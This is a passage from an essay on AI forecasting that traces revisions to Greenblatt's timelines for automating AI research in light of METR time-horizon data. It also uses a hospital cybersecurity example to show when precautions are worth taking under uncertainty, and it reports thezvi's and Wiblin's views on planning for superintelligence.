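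One reader replied that people were relying heavily on METR's time horizons, which were only one data set and might not mean what everyone thought. This turned out to be a good objection, because in spring 2026 Greenblatt wrote that he had expected horizons on easily checked tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's set, but now believed they were about 20 times as long.

By then he had raised his probability for the end of 2028, effectively the same date, from about 15% to a bit below 30%, though for full automation in the strictest sense he said perhaps 26%. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both been better than he expected, but he didn't think that was much reason to change his mind, since some models are bound to be large improvements. Then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. METR's time horizon had also doubled roughly every three and a half months in 2025, much faster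 than the 170 days he had forecast, and he had seen AI complete very large projects.

He also weighed the evidence against this, which was that AI still had poor judgment and was improving more slowly there than in its other skills. More useful AI should speed up AI research, but his forecasts already assumed that progress would accelerate as AI got closer to automating the work, so he didn't add a separate revision that would count the effect twice.

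After two revisions in fifteen months, Greenblatt was almost back where he had started. That doesn't make the August revision a mistake, because a year without the expected burst was evidence for slower progress. The evidence against slower progress came the following winter. His forecast of 170-day doublings does look too slow. His later forecast, which thezvi reports as AI speeding up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, is probably too low as well, since it is well below METR's November estimate for Anthropic.

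METR's figures imply that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast, since AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the gain. Greenblatt had calculated a very similar speedup, 1.75 times, for a real fourfold gain in labour, and had said that such a gain would radically shorten his forecasts. Anyone who accepts both his model and METR's central estimate should therefore revise their beliefs substantially. But at the bottom of METR's range, Greenblatt's lower expectation would have been about right.

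### Acting before you are convinced

It can be sensible to prepare for something that probably won't happen. If a precaution costs $C$ and would avoid harm worth $H$, and the harm has probability $p$ without it, the precaution is worth taking when

$$pH > C$$

Suppose a hospital group reads a warning like the one about Mythos Preview. Its security team thinks there is a 5% chance that attackers will use such a model to break into its systems in the next three months, which would cost $10 million. Emergency repairs would prevent four out of five such attacks and cost $200,000 in overtime and cancelled appointments. The expected saving is 5% of 80% of $10 million, or $400,000, so the hospitals should make the repairs even though the team is 95% sure that no such attack is coming in that time.

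The precaution pays for itself if the probability of an attack is above 2.5%. Suppose that, before the work starts, government testers report that the model fails against networks like the hospitals', and that this result is five times as likely if no attack is coming. The probability of an attack falls to about 1% and the expected saving to about $80,000, so the hospitals should wait for their normal repairs. The drop of four percentage points reverses the decision, although a change that small would hardly matter in an argument about the model.

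Critics of such warnings say that false alarms reduce trust. If each warning has a 5% chance of being followed by an attack, there is a 60% chance that ten separate warnings will pass without one. Staff who have given up ten weekends may then ignore the eleventh warning, which could be correct.

This is a good objection, and the hospitals can include it in the cost. If each false alarm does $150,000 of damage to future cooperation, the expected cost of the repairs rises from $200,000 to about $342,000, which is still worth paying. At $250,000 of damage, it rises to about $437,000, and the hospitals should choose something cheaper, such as repairing only the systems that attackers can reach from the internet. They can also protect trust by telling staff from the beginning that the chance of an attack is about 5%, because people who have heard "5%" ten times have much less reason to feel deceived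 than people who were told an attack was coming.

The calculation is much less useful when people disagree about the probability. For the extreme events in METR's pilot, the experts' median probabilities were at least 36 times the superforecasters'. If both groups expected the same harm, the experts could justify spending at least 36 times as much to avoid it. Because the result depends so heavily on a guess, it is usually better to start with precautions that are cheap, easy to reverse and useful under several forecasts.

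thezvi makes a similar point about planning for superintelligence, which he thinks could arrive in 2027 but might well not. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, and also bad if it has no fallback should things take longer. Wiblin's case illustrates how a modest change in belief can affect someone's view of what to do. The evidence from the first half of 2026 brought his expected date for AGI forward by only about a year, and he still thought it might not come until the mid-2030s. But he had decided against signing a well-known call for a pause in 2023, and he now believed that the benefits of slowing down were close to outweighing the costs.
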